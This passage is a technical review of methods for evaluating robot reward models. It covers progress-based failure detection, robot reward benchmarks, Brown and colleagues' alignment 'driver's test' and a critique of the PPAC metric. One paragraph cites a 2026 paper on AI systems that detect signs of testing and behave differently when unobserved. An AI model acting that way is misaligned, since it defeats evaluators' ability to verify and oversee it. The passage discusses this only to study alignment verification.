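Failed attempts can test whether GVL distinguishes success from failure. GVL can classify a video as a success if its VOC is above 0.5. On six simulated two-armed tasks where roughly half the attempts succeeded, this rule was right 71% of the time, or 75% with one worked example, compared with about 50% for guessing.

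Videos with mistakes need a different score, because correct predictions should sometimes fall. If a robot drops a cup halfway through a task and picks it up again, the correct percentages might be 0, 25, 50, 10, 35, 60 and 100. A perfect model gets a VOC of 0.82 on this video, while the frame counter gets 1 if the frames are in order. *Beyond Monotonic Progress* (2026) therefore calculates VOC only on clean successes. For videos with retries, it checks whether the predicted value drops at the mistake and recovers afterwards.

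*RoboValue* (2026) builds this contrast into a benchmark. Three of its six trajectory types begin with the same failure, after which the robot either continues without correcting the error, tries to correct it and fails, or corrects it successfully. A model that rewards any attempt at a correction can't distinguish the failed correction from the successful one. Some of the other trajectories repeat actions, so that similar-looking frames represent different amounts of progress. Others complete the subtasks in a different valid order.

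*Robometer* (2026), a reward model trained partly on comparisons between trajectories, detects failures from drops or stalls in its predicted progress. Its examples of failure include spilled objects, robots that stop too early, and robots that smoothly carry out the wrong instruction. An evaluator can easily create the last kind by pairing an expert video with an instruction for a different task, and the frame counter would still predict 100% progress at the end.

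### Results on recent benchmarks

By 2026, the best models had almost reached the maximum VOC, but they did much worse on tests that include bad behaviour.

| Test | What it measures | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| RobometerBench, successful videos | VOC | 0.996 for *FLORA* on unfamiliar data |
| RBM-EVAL-OOD, mixed quality | Kendall's tau-a between predicted and actual quality | 0.292 for a progress-only version of *Robometer* |
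| *FLORA*'s dense-reward test | Finding the moments when a robot acts poorly or fails | Macro F1 of 46.2 out of 100 for *FLORA* |

*FLORA* (2026) reports a macro F1 of 46.2 for its own reward model, the best result on the test of finding mistakes. Macro F1 combines the share of labelled moments a model finds with the share of its detections that are correct, then averages over the categories. The model orders the frames of a successful video almost perfectly but still has trouble finding mistakes.

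*RynnValue* (2026) reports the tau-a result for a version of *Robometer* trained to predict progress without comparisons between trajectories. The test contains failed, suboptimal and successful attempts from six data sets. Ignoring ties, a tau-a of 0.292 means that the model orders about 65% of pairs correctly. Results on individual data sets ranged from 0.083 to 0.533, or about 54% to 77% of pairs. If each trajectory's score is its final predicted progress, the frame counter gives every attempt a score of 100%. All pairs are then tied, so its tau-a is 0, even though its VOC on unshuffled videos is a perfect 1.

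RoboRewardBench measures errors in the reward itself across 2,831 robot episodes. Unlike VOC, it penalizes a model whose rewards are in the right order but the wrong size. *Robo2Process* (2026) reports that, on one part of this benchmark, extra training on how tasks unfold lowered a smaller model's average error from 1.089 to 1.046 but raised a larger model's from 0.996 to 1.018.

Published scores may not be directly comparable even when they seem to come from the same benchmark. *RynnValue* reports 976 trajectories in the test of unfamiliar data introduced with *Robometer*, while *FLORA* reports 567 in its version. *FLORA* also takes the results for specialised reward models from their own publications, which used different protocols. An evaluator choosing between two models should run both on the same videos, with the same number and order of frames.

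## Building a short pass-or-fail test of alignment

A graded score such as the TAC helps an engineer choose between two candidates, but it doesn't show whether either is good enough to use. Licensing authorities have the same problem with human drivers and solve it with a short, standard test. Brown and colleagues wanted a similar "driver's test" for robots, with the fewest questions needed to separate agents with the right values from agents with the wrong ones. An evaluator could write the test once and give it to any agent.

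### What counts as aligned

Brown and colleagues call a policy π ε-value aligned if, in every state s,

V\*(s) − V^π(s) ≤ ε

As before, V\*(s) is the return of an optimal policy from s under the true reward, and V^π(s) is the return of π. Exact alignment means ε = 0. The condition must hold in every state, including those the agent rarely reaches, so a car that drives perfectly on the road but would speed up on the pavement is not exactly aligned.

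An ideal test uses as few questions as possible while limiting both false positives (passing a misaligned agent) and false negatives (failing an aligned one).

Brown and colleagues connect behaviour with rewards by assuming that the agent is rational, meaning that it takes only actions that are optimal under its own reward function. A rational agent is exactly aligned if every policy that is optimal under its reward function is also optimal under the true reward. If the agent's reward function is the candidate, the test for robots also tests reward models.

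The word "every" makes this stricter than membership in the consistent reward set, which requires only that the expert's policy be one of the optimal ones.

### From feature counts to inequalities

Suppose the true reward and the candidate are both weighted sums of the same features, such as being on the road or at the destination. Write R(s) = w · φ(s), where φ(s) lists the features of state s and w lists their weights. Returns are then weighted sums too:

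Q(s, a) = w · Φ(s, a)

Φ(s, a) is the expected discounted feature count. It records how much of each feature the agent can expect to collect if it takes action a in state s and then follows the person's optimal policy.

Now take an action a that is optimal for the person and an action b that isn't. The candidate's weights w′ agree with the person about this choice if

w′ · (Φ(s, a) − Φ(s, b)) > 0

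Each such inequality keeps half of all possible weights. The weights that satisfy all the inequalities form the aligned reward polytope. If the differences in feature counts are the rows of a matrix Δ, a candidate with weights w′ passes the test if Δw′ > 0. The evaluator computes Δ once from the true reward and can then test any number of candidates without finding each one's optimal policy.

The all-zero reward fails because it makes the left side 0, and 0 is not greater than 0. The consistent reward set uses ≥ instead, so it includes the all-zero reward. The strict inequality also excludes a candidate that gives the same return for stopping at a red light and driving through it, because that candidate makes running the light optimal as well as the expert's policy.

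Brown and colleagues argue that a candidate that passes the test is exactly aligned. If every wrong action has a lower return under the candidate than every right one, switching to a wrong action never raises the return. The person's policy is therefore optimal under the candidate, and a policy that takes any wrong action is not optimal.

### What a pass and a fail show

If the person has exactly one best action in every state, a candidate passes if and only if the person's policy is its only optimal policy. A fail means that at least one of the candidate's optimal policies chooses a wrong action in some state, but the test doesn't measure how much worse that action is. In the earlier food example, a candidate that gave the cake 1 and the muffin 0.99 would fail, although choosing the cake lowers the expert's reward by only 0.01.

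Ties complicate both results. Suppose a driver is equally happy with two parking spaces but would never use the no-parking zone. A candidate ranks space 1 first, the zone second and space 2 last. An agent trained on it always parks in space 1, which suits the driver, but the candidate fails the test because it ranks the zone above space 2. Brown and colleagues claim only that their condition is sufficient, so a fail on its own doesn't prove misalignment.

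Ties can also allow a bad candidate to pass the test, and the proof doesn't account for this. Suppose a driver can stop at a café, worth 2, or carry on to a fork where both turnings lead to views worth 1, so stopping is best. A candidate values the café at 2, the left view at 1 and the right view at 2.5. The test checks nothing at the fork, because neither turning is wrong. At the café, it values carrying on by what the driver would do at the fork, so it compares 2 with 1 if the driver would turn left, or with 1.75 if the driver would pick at random. The candidate passes either way, but an agent trained on it drives past the café and turns right.

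An evaluator can close this gap by repeating the calculation for each way of breaking the tie, since comparing 2 with 2.5 exposes the misaligned candidate. Ties between routes with identical feature counts are common in gridworlds but don't cause this problem, because every candidate built from those features values the routes equally.

### Two questions about an island

Brown and colleagues illustrate the method with a gridworld in which a robot crosses an island. The green goal cell gives a reward of 50 and ends the episode, each white ground cell gives −1, and each blue water cell gives −50. Two trajectory comparisons are enough to verify the alignment of any rational robot in this gridworld. One checks that the robot prefers reaching the goal to visiting more white cells, and the other that it prefers visiting white cells to visiting blue ones.

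A simplified version with a discount factor of 0.9 shows how the questions work. Let g, w and b be the candidate's rewards for green, white and blue. The robot starts on a white cell next to the goal, and can either step straight onto the goal or wait for one step first:

- Going now collects 1 white and 0.9 green.
- Waiting collects 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 white and 0.9² = 0.81 green.

The candidate should prefer going now, so 0.09g − 0.9w > 0, or g > 10w. The water question uses two routes of equal length that differ only in their second cell, which is white on one and blue on the other. The candidate should prefer the route with the white cell, so 0.9w − 0.9b > 0, or w > b.

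| Reward function | Green | White | Blue | Goal question | Water question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 50 | −1 | −50 | 5.4 | 44.1 | Pass |
| Candidate A | 10 | −1 | −20 | 1.8 | 17.1 | Pass |
| Candidate B | 50 | 6 | −50 | −0.9 | 50.4 | Fail |
| All-zero reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Fail |

Candidate A passes even though its numbers are quite different from those of the true reward. Candidate B fails even though it ranks the three colours correctly. An engineer might have added its bonus of 6 for white cells to keep the robot out of the water. But staying on white cells forever is worth 6/(1 − 0.9) = 60, while stepping onto the goal is worth 6 + 0.9 × 50 = 51, so the robot never finishes. This is the same mistake as in the Hungry-Thirsty reward function that made standing at the water optimal. Candidate B would have passed with any bonus below 5.

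Adding a question doesn't always improve the test. Suppose the evaluator adds a question where the robot starts on a blue cell next to the goal. The same calculation gives g > 10b. Any candidate with g > 10w and w > b already satisfies this, so the new question can never change the result.

For longer lists, Brown and colleagues find redundant questions with linear programming, a method for maximizing a weighted sum under linear constraints. They set aside one inequality and search for weights that violate it while satisfying all the others. If none exist, they remove the question permanently. They also delete near-duplicates and questions in which both options have the same feature counts.

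### What the evaluator can ask

Brown and colleagues show that an evaluator who can't see the weights directly can ask other kinds of questions instead, which take different amounts of work. In the table, k is the number of features and d is the largest number of states that can follow any one action.

| What the evaluator asks for | Questions needed | Exact verification? | What it takes to test a reward model |
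|---|---|---|---|
| Reward weights | 1 | Yes | Reading the weights |
| Rewards in chosen states | At most k | Yes | Running the model on those states |
| Optimal values | At most k(d + 1) | Yes | Planning or training |
| Trajectory preferences | 2 on the island | Yes, if the questions are strict enough | Computing returns |
| Actions | No finite number is enough | No | A trained policy |

The evaluator can recover the weights from rewards by solving linear equations. On the island, one reading for each colour is enough. If the readings are noisy, the evaluator can take more and fit the weights by regression. The evaluator can also compute rewards from optimal values, using R(s) = Q\*(s, a) − γE[V\*(s′)], where the average is over the possible next states s′. With three features and four possible next states, this method takes at most 3 × 5 = 15 questions.

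Trajectory preferences are the most convenient choice for many reward models, because the evaluator only has to compute returns. The trajectories don't have to come from a sensible policy. For example, candidate B failed on a question about a robot waiting beside the goal, which nobody would train a robot to do. Brown and colleagues add that random comparisons shrink the region of surviving weights exponentially, so relatively few are needed to approximate the polytope closely.

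Actions are the only evidence available when the agent is a black box, and they can never settle the matter. A policy that makes the right choice 90% of the time in some state will still give 20 right answers in a row about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12). Brown and colleagues prove that no finite number of observed actions can verify exact alignment, unless the evaluator assumes something more about the policy. Even finding the best approximate test is impractical, since it would mean listing the misaligned policies and searching through combinations of states. They therefore propose three shortcuts for choosing the states to ask about:

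- The critical-state heuristic picks states where the best action beats the average action by more than a chosen threshold.
- SCOT (Set Cover Optimal Teaching) is an algorithm that finds a small set of trajectories from which a learner could work out the true reward. The test asks for the agent's action at each state along them.
- ARP-bb, a black-box version of the aligned reward polytope, removes the redundant inequalities and asks for an action only in the states that the remaining ones come from.

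An exactly aligned agent always passes these tests because it always answers with an optimal action. A misaligned agent can also pass, since it may take the right action in a state only because it plans to do something wrong afterwards.

On the island, ARP-bb tests the agent in two states, SCOT tests it along a whole route that starts near the water, and the critical-state test includes many redundant questions. Brown and colleagues compared the tests on random gridworlds with 50 misaligned agents. The tests based on weights and trajectory preferences had no errors. SCOT was nearly perfect, while ARP-bb needed fewer questions but passed more misaligned agents. The critical-state test got longer as the grid grew, even when the number of features stayed the same, and its accuracy depended heavily on the threshold.

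For a reward model, action questions also have the main drawback of the rollout method, since a wrong answer might come from bad training.

### Writing the test without a true reward

So far the evaluator has used the true reward to compute Δ. For a person who can't state a reward function, Brown and colleagues build the test from the person's preferences:

1. An algorithm shows the person pairs of trajectories, choosing pairs whose answers should be most informative. It uses the answers to estimate which reward weights are likely.
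2. The evaluator deletes repeated questions. The algorithm sometimes asks the same thing twice because it allows for mistakes.
3. The evaluator averages the likely weights, uses them to estimate how much better the preferred trajectory is, and drops every question where the gap is smaller than ε.
4. Linear programming removes the redundant questions.

A candidate passes if it agrees with the person on every question that is left.

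The filter in step 3 allows for small errors in a candidate. Suppose the average weights are 0.8 for progress and −0.6 for closeness to other cars, and one trajectory is one unit higher than another on both features. The estimated reward gap is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. If ε is 0.5, the evaluator drops this pair because an acceptable candidate could rank either trajectory higher.

This version only approximates the polytope, so it loses the guarantee. It can also be too strict, because the exact polytope is built by comparing right actions with wrong ones, while an elicitation algorithm often generates questions about two poor trajectories. How a reward function ranks two kinds of crash doesn't matter if the car always drives well. When Brown and colleagues generated extra questions at random and answered them with the estimated reward, almost no reward functions passed.

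Some of that strictness is useful for agents that may be unable to reach the best outcome, as in the earlier example of states A, B and C. But a test that nearly every reward model fails doesn't help us choose one.

### Results in a driving simulator

Brown and colleagues tried this in a simulator where a car shares the road with another. A program answered in place of the person, according to a hidden true reward. They built tests from 10, 25, 50 or 100 answers, repeated the experiment ten times, and tried values of ε from 0 to 5. They adjusted the reward functions under test so that about half were aligned, so guessing would be right about half the time.

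The best tests were 100% accurate. One of them used only six of the 100 questions that the simulated person had answered. Going beyond 50 answers brought little improvement.

To decide which reward functions were aligned, the researchers checked whether each one agreed with the true reward on a much larger pool of questions, drawn from at least 1,000 and filtered by the same ε. The perfect score therefore shows that six questions can give the same result as a long test of the same kind, but not that agents trained on the passing reward functions would drive well.

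A pilot with human preferences was more realistic, and its accuracy peaked at 72%. The researchers supplied the preferences themselves. They had no true reward to check against, so they computed an optimal trajectory for each reward function, watched it, and labelled the function aligned if the driving looked reasonable. They call this procedure "unjustified" because one good trajectory doesn't show what the function would reward in states that a reasonable driver rarely reaches.

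The 72% is also the best result over all the values of ε, reached at about ε = 1. With a smaller ε, noisy questions caused too many good reward functions to fail. With a larger one, too many bad reward functions passed. An evaluator who had to choose ε in advance would probably do somewhat worse. Even at its best, the test gave the wrong verdict on more than one reward function in four, which is too many for a test meant to certify alignment. Brown and colleagues leave a full user study to future work.

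Later work on real robots has not simply adopted the test. Karnan (2024), in *Aligning Robot Navigation Behaviors with Human Intentions and Preferences*, calls verification an open area of research. He checked one learned navigation policy by measuring how far the robot's path strayed from a human's.

### Whether the method needs the true reward

Two later papers disagree about what the method requires. Muslimani and colleagues list it as requiring a ground-truth reward, but Wang and colleagues group it with methods that use available evidence, such as demonstrations or trajectory preferences.

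Both descriptions are right about part of the paper. The exact polytope, the proofs and the three action heuristics all start from a known true reward, as Muslimani and colleagues say. The driving experiments use tests built from preferences alone, which fits Wang and colleagues' description, except that the method elicits comparisons rather than demonstrations. An evaluator without the true reward can therefore use only the version that has no guarantee and scored 72% with human answers.

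Muslimani and colleagues make two other criticisms that apply to both versions. The verdict is binary, so it can't rank two candidates that both fail. The method also defines alignment by optimal policies, so it doesn't assess how a reward function ranks an agent's behaviour during learning, which matters if the agent learns while deployed.

### What the guarantee assumes

The guarantee holds only if the candidate is a weighted sum of the features used to write the test. Suppose a neural network gives the island's correct rewards everywhere except on one white cell, where it outputs 100. If neither question involves a route over that cell, the network passes both, but the robot trained on it stands on that cell forever. The proof doesn't cover this case because weights on three colours can't represent a preference for a single cell.

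Brown and colleagues call this their biggest assumption and offer three replies. The features can be complicated, and can even come from a neural network whose last layer is a weighted sum. Robots can sometimes detect that their features don't explain what a person is telling them, and ask for new ones. And a test based on imperfect features may still be a useful approximation. These replies make the assumption more plausible for robots that learn their features together with a person, but they help less with a finished reward model from elsewhere, whose features the evaluator may not know. For such a model, a fail on an important question is still informative, but how much a pass shows depends on which questions were chosen.

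The assumption that the agent is rational is also strong, because training rarely produces a perfectly optimal policy. A pass therefore applies only to the reward model, and an agent trained on it can still drive badly.

### Two environments instead of many questions

Passing a test in one environment doesn't show that a candidate will work in another. But Brown and colleagues prove that two test environments are enough to verify a rational agent in every environment with the same states and rewards, if the evaluator knows the true reward and can build any test environment. The proof doesn't require shared features.

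The method rescales the true reward so that the worst state has a reward of 0 and the best has 1, then offers the agent gambles. In every other state, the agent can either stay there forever or take a gamble that leads to the best state with probability α and to the worst state otherwise. An agent whose rescaled reward for the state is r′ should stay if r′ is greater than α and gamble if it is smaller. One environment sets α slightly below the true rescaled reward r in each state, so the agent should stay everywhere. The other sets α slightly above r, so the agent should gamble everywhere. An agent that does both must have an r′ close to r in every state.

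The margin on each side is ε(1 − γ)/2. If the rewards differ by no more than this, the return of any policy changes by at most ε/2. The agent's chosen policy can look up to ε/2 better than it is, and the best policy up to ε/2 worse, so the agent loses at most ε.

A cautious driver values arriving at 10, staying parked at 0 and crashing at −200. On a scale where crashing is 0 and arriving is 1, staying parked is worth 200/210 ≈ 0.952. With ε = 1 and γ = 0.9, the margin is 0.05. In the low environment, driving succeeds 90.2% of the time, so the agent should stay parked. In the high environment, the probability of success is capped at 1, so the agent should drive. The original reward function values a crash at −50, which makes staying parked worth only 50/60 ≈ 0.833 after rescaling. An agent trained on it therefore drives in the low environment and fails the test.

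The two-question test is hard to use in practice. For each question, the agent has to reveal its whole policy, so a world with 10,000 states takes about 20,000 answers. The evaluator also has to set the margin for the largest discount factor the agent might use, and at γ = 0.99 the margin shrinks to 0.005. The proof shows only that passing is sufficient for alignment. An agent whose reward is off by slightly more than the margin in a single state fails, even though it would lose less than ε in every state.

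*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, that a finite amount of observed behaviour may not be enough to determine whether a system is aligned. The results are compatible because they concern different agents. The 2026 paper considers systems that can detect signs of testing and behave differently without them. Brown and colleagues assume an agent that pursues one fixed reward function in every environment, so its choices in the test show what it would do elsewhere. A reward model that takes only states and actions as input can't give different answers just because someone is testing it.

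## Ranking intermediate policies for a finer score

The TAC can't distinguish between two candidates that both order every judged pair correctly. Suppose the evidence is recordings of an expert driver and a mediocre one. Most candidates that reward anything like good driving, including some with serious faults, will give the expert's trips the higher return.

Wang and colleagues introduced the Policy Preference Alignment Coefficient (PPAC) to get a finer score from the same recordings. They build a series of policies that starts with an imitation of the mediocre driver and moves towards the expert. A good candidate should give each policy a higher return than the one before. A faulty candidate may rank the first and last policies correctly but put those in between in the wrong order.

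### From two sets of recordings to a score

PPAC needs pairs of trajectories that begin in the same state, one preferred and one rejected. Wang and colleagues assume that all the preferred trajectories come from one expert policy, which is optimal under the true reward, and that all the rejected ones come from one other policy. Many data sets don't fit this assumption. In a ranking of 12 trajectories, for example, the middle ones are preferred in some pairs and rejected in others.

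The calculation has five steps:

1. Use the preferred trajectories to estimate the expert's action values. Q^E(s, a) is the return from taking action a in state s and then following the expert.
2. Train a policy to imitate the rejected trajectories.
3. Move this policy towards the expert in small updates, and keep K of the resulting policies as stages.
4. Run every stage from the starting state of each pair, and average the candidate's returns.
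5. For each starting state, compute Spearman's rank correlation between the candidate's ranking of the stages and their order in the series. The PPAC is the average of these correlations.

The third step uses a rule called Demonstration-Guided Policy Improvement (DGPI):

π_new(a | s) ∝ π(a | s) × exp(Â(s, a) / α)

Â(s, a) = Q^E(s, a) − Σ_b π(b | s) Q^E(s, b)

The surrogate advantage Â measures how much better action a is than the current policy's average action, assuming the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The constant α controls the size of the update. If one action is worth 10 more than another and α is 10, each update multiplies the odds of choosing the better one by e, about 2.7.

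Suppose there are five stages, and from one starting state the candidate gives them average returns of −20, −5, 3, 2 and 10. The third and fourth are in the wrong order, which gives a correlation of 0.9. If the candidate orders all five correctly from a second starting state, the PPAC is (0.9 + 1) / 2 = 0.95.

Wang and colleagues describe PPAC as using only trajectory comparisons, but the fourth step also needs an environment or simulator in which the evaluator can run the stages from chosen starting states. The TAC needs only the recordings. With 20 stages and 50 starting states, PPAC takes at least 1,000 runs, many with policies known to be mediocre. That is fine in a simulator but hard to justify with a real car. Adding candidates takes little extra work because the evaluator can score the same runs with each one.

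### Estimating the expert's action values

The first step uses SPOIL (Saddle-Point Offline Imitation Learning), an algorithm from *Inverse Q-Learning Done Right* (Moulin, Neu and Viano, 2025). SPOIL learns to imitate an expert from recordings alone. It starts with a policy that acts at random and alternates between two updates. A critic looks for the action values Q that make the expert's recorded actions look as much better as possible than the current policy's:

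average over the expert's recorded states of [Q(s, expert's action) − Σ_b π(b | s) Q(s, b)]

The policy then shifts towards the actions to which the critic assigns high values. If the critic's largest possible gap is small, the policy must be nearly as good as the expert. This is because the policy's own action values are among the critic's possible values, and with them the gap equals the true difference in return (up to a constant factor).

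Moulin and colleagues prove that SPOIL can match any expert to within an error ε, however complicated the expert's policy is. The number of recorded decisions required grows with 1/ε² if action values are linear in known features, and with 1/ε⁴ in a more general setting.

These guarantees cover the return of SPOIL's policy, but PPAC discards that policy and keeps the last critic. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work for the claim that the critic converges to the expert's action values, but the theorems for SPOIL don't establish this. There is also reason to doubt it, because the critic is trained to exaggerate the gap. In the earlier food example, the expert always chose a muffin worth 1 over a cake worth 0.99 and a soup worth −1. If the critic can assign any values from −1 to 1, it maximizes the gap by assigning 1 to the muffin and −1 to any other food the policy sometimes picks, so the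 cake can score as low as the soup.

SPOIL's guarantees also assume a finite set of actions, which many robots don't have. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that PPAC depends on accurate estimates of the expert's values and that the stages may not improve steadily when there are few recordings.

### An update that makes the policy worse

An exact DGPI update is not guaranteed to raise the policy's true value in every state, even when the expert's action values are perfect. Wang and colleagues claim that it always does, and that repeated updates eventually reach the expert. PPAC treats the order of the stages as the correct answer, and that order depends on the first claim.

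Suppose a driver comes to a junction. The slow road is safe and pays 0.5. The mountain road leads to a sharp bend, which pays 1 if the driver takes it well and −10 if not. There is no discounting. The expert chooses the mountain road and takes the bend well, for a return of 1. The starting policy chooses the mountain road 10% of the time, and takes the bend well only 0.1% of the time. Its values are:

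- At the bend: 0.001 × 1 + 0.999 × (−10) = −9.989
- At the junction: 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × (−9.989) ≈ −0.549

DGPI values the mountain road at 1, because the expert would take the bend well, and the slow road at 0.5. With α = 10, the update raises the probability of choosing the mountain road from 10% to about 10.5%. It also roughly triples the probability of taking the bend well, but only to 0.3%. The value at the junction becomes

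0.8954 × 0.5 + 0.1046 × (−9.967) ≈ −0.595

The policy has become slightly better at the bend, but not by enough to make up for going there more often. Further updates make things worse before they get better:

| Updates | Chooses the mountain road | Takes the bend well | Value at the junction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 0.1% | −0.549 |
| 1 | 10.5% | 0.3% | −0.595 |
| 2 | 10.9% | 0.9% | −0.638 |
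| 3 | 11.4% | 2.6% | −0.667 |
| 4 | 11.9% | 7.5% | −0.656 |
| 5 | 12.5% | 19.7% | −0.541 |

If the first five policies in this table were the stages, the true reward would have a correlation of −0.9 with the supposedly correct order.

The value falls because Â assumes the expert takes over after one action, while the policy has to keep driving by itself. An update based on the policy's own advantage would make the mountain road less likely and raise the value at the junction to about 0.108. Smaller updates don't fix this, since the first update with α = 100 still lowers the value to −0.554. The value also falls with discounting, from −0.539 to −0.583 at a discount factor of 0.99.

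Wang and colleagues put their proofs in an online supplement. An extra assumption there could exclude this case, but the proposition in the paper includes no such assumption. The proposition would hold if every task consisted of a single decision, because the expert would then have nothing left to take over.

PPAC can hide the problem because it spaces its stages roughly evenly by surrogate value, the average of Q^E over the policy's actions. In this example, five evenly spaced stages would skip the whole dip, since the second stage would come after about 29 updates, when the true value has risen to 0.66. But skipping the dip is luck, because the surrogate value rises with every update and so can't be used to detect a fall in the true value.

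### Two other ways to build the series

Researchers had already found ways to rank policies automatically, mainly to train reward models. *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) introduced D-REX (Disturbance-based Reward Extrapolation). D-REX trains a policy to imitate the demonstrations, then replaces a share ε of its actions with random ones. It ranks trajectories with less noise higher. At ε = 1 the policy is completely random, so the method only requires the imitation to be clearly better than chance.

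Their theoretical argument counts mistakes. Suppose there are many possible actions, only one of which is best in each state, and that the imitating policy picks it with probability β. Over T decisions, the expected number of wrong actions is

T × (1 − β(1 − ε))

With T = 100 and β = 0.8, that gives 20 mistakes without noise, 60 at ε = 0.5 and 100 at ε = 1. But more mistakes don't always lower the return, since a car stuck against a kerb may do better with some random steering. The calculation also treats the states as independent, so it ignores how one mistake leads to another. The paper gives a bound that allows for this, but it shows only that the noisy policy's return is at most the optimal return plus a positive amount, which is true of any policy.

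The experimental evidence is stronger. Brown, Goo and Niekum found that returns fell almost steadily as noise increased in two simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) warns that this may not hold in more complex domains.

*Improving Reward Model Generalization from Adversarial Process Enhanced Preferences* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduces APEC, which takes its policies from adversarial imitation learning. One network learns to distinguish the agent's behaviour from the expert's, while the agent learns to make its behaviour harder to distinguish. Policies saved later in training should therefore be better. Zhang and colleagues developed APEC because automatically generated preferences often cover too little of the possible behaviour. They report a proof that the pairs of policies they select are in the right order. Wang and colleagues object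 that APEC doesn't guarantee improvement from each policy to the next. Both claims can be true, because APEC selects its pairs and can leave out the doubtful ones.

Wang and colleagues tested a variant of PPAC based on each method. The noise variant, PPAC-BC, adds Gaussian noise of increasing size, whereas D-REX replaces some actions with uniformly random ones, so poor results for PPAC-BC are only indirect evidence against D-REX. The other variant, PPAC-AIL, uses policies saved during adversarial imitation training.

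### The DoorKey and HalfCheetah experiments

The first task, DoorKey, is an eight-by-eight gridworld where the agent must pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal. The true reward is higher when the agent arrives sooner. In the second task, HalfCheetah, a simulated robot earns reward for running forwards and loses some for using too much force.

| | DoorKey | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|
| Task instances | 10 | 1 |
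| Trajectories from the expert | 5 per instance | 50 |
| Trajectories from the mid-level policy | 5 per instance | 50 |
| Stages in the series | 5 | 20 |

Wang and colleagues created the preference data without human judgments. They trained an agent on the true reward until it did well and used its trajectories as the preferred ones. The rejected trajectories came from a version of the agent saved partway through training.

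They scored five reward functions in each task. One was the true reward, and another was the same reward with potential-based shaping, which should get the same score. Two more added a small or a large bonus for an unrelated goal, such as visiting a particular cell in DoorKey or keeping the body at a certain height in HalfCheetah. The last, meant to contain no information, was constant in DoorKey and random in HalfCheetah. The tables show STARC with its sign reversed, so that higher is better in every column.

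DoorKey, averaged over the ten instances:

| Reward function | STARC, reversed | TAC | PPAC-BC | PPAC-AIL | PPAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Shaped copy | −1.32 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| Small bonus | −1.66 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.64 |
| Large bonus | −1.73 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.62 | 0.48 |
| Constant | −1.60 | −1.00 | −0.91 | −0.94 | −0.94 |

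HalfCheetah:

| Reward function | STARC, reversed | TAC | PPAC-BC | PPAC-AIL | PPAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Shaped copy | −0.67 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Small bonus | −0.25 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.75 |
| Large bonus | −0.81 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.95 | 0.52 |
| Random | −1.89 | −1.00 | −0.95 | −0.95 | −0.93 |

PPAC was the only measure that ranked the five functions in the intended order in both tasks and gave the shaped copy the same score as the true reward. PPAC-BC did both in HalfCheetah but not in DoorKey, where it scored the true reward below the function with the small bonus. PPAC-AIL ranked the functions correctly in DoorKey but gave the first four nearly the same score in HalfCheetah.

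The top row of each table also tests the series itself. If every stage were better than the last and the runs were long enough to measure this accurately, the true reward would score exactly 1. PPAC came close, at 0.98 and 0.99, so its stages were nearly in the right order in these two tasks, though this isn't guaranteed in general. The 0.83 for PPAC-BC in DoorKey suggests that its series was less reliable. An evaluator without the true reward can't run this check, so if a candidate scores 0.6, either the candidate or the series could be at fault. Asking a person to compare recordings from a few of the stages would help to tell which.

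The tables give no margins of error, and the 50 starting states for HalfCheetah may add less information than expected. A single Spearman correlation over 20 stages can take only certain values. Every score for PPAC and its variants in the HalfCheetah table matches one of these values to four decimal places, except PPAC's 0.9873 for the true reward and its shaped copy, so the starting states probably all produced much the same ranking.

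STARC seems to be bounded, although Wang and colleagues call it unbounded and say this makes its scores hard to interpret. If it scales two reward functions with the same measure of size it uses to compare them, each ends up with a size of 1 (or 0 if nothing is left after standardising), so the distance between them is at most 2. All ten distances in the tables are below 2. The poor scores for the shaped copies are a better reason for caution, although errors in estimating the distance could explain them.

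### Was the comparison with the TAC fair?

The TAC gave a perfect score to four of the five functions in both tasks. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that pairwise preferences carry too little information for a fine-grained score. But every pair in the test compared an expert with the same mid-level policy, so the TAC was based on almost the same comparison repeated 50 times in HalfCheetah and five times in each instance of DoorKey. A function scores 1 if it gives the expert clearly more reward than the mid-level policy, even if it has other faults.

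Muslimani and colleagues recommend a more varied set of trajectories than this, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues call the TAC a strong measure of alignment only when the set is large and diverse enough. A fairer test would have included a trajectory that pursues the unrelated goal. A person would rank it below the expert's, but the function with the large bonus might well rank it above, which would have lowered that function's TAC.

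The difference between lists and pairs also matters less than the paper suggests. The TAC accepts policies as well as single trajectories, so an evaluator can apply it to PPAC's stages. Five stages form ten pairs, and a candidate that swaps the third and fourth stages orders nine of them correctly. Its TAC is 0.8 and its Spearman correlation is 0.9, so both measures detect the error. PPAC's advantage in these experiments probably came from the extra policies.

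The experiments show that an evaluator with a simulator and only two kinds of recording can get a more informative score by building the stages than by applying the TAC to the recordings alone. An evaluator who can collect varied trajectories and have people judge them may not need the stages, but these experiments didn't test that.

### Why uninformative rewards scored close to −1

If all trajectories have the same length, a constant reward gives them the same return and the TAC is 0/0. But in DoorKey the constant reward had a TAC of exactly −1, probably because the episodes had different lengths. An episode ends when the agent reaches the goal, so the expert's episodes are shorter. If the expert takes 20 steps, the mid-level policy takes 60 and the reward is 1 per step, their undiscounted returns are 20 and 60, so the constant reward always ranks the mid-level policy higher. The PPAC of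 −0.94 also fits this explanation, because Spearman's correlation would be undefined if all the returns were tied.

If this is right, the constant reward did contain information, and its sign determined the result. A constant of −1 would have had a TAC of 1. It would also have been a sensible reward function for DoorKey, since an agent can best limit the penalty by reaching the goal quickly.

Because of the same effect, adding a constant to every reward can change the PPAC when runs differ in length, although Wang and colleagues state that it does not. Their claim is true when all runs have the same length or never end. In DoorKey, the true return is never more than 1, so adding 1 per step would change the returns in the example to about 21 and 61 at most, and the expert would rank last. Evaluators should therefore be careful with the PPAC, as with the TAC, when episodes can end early.

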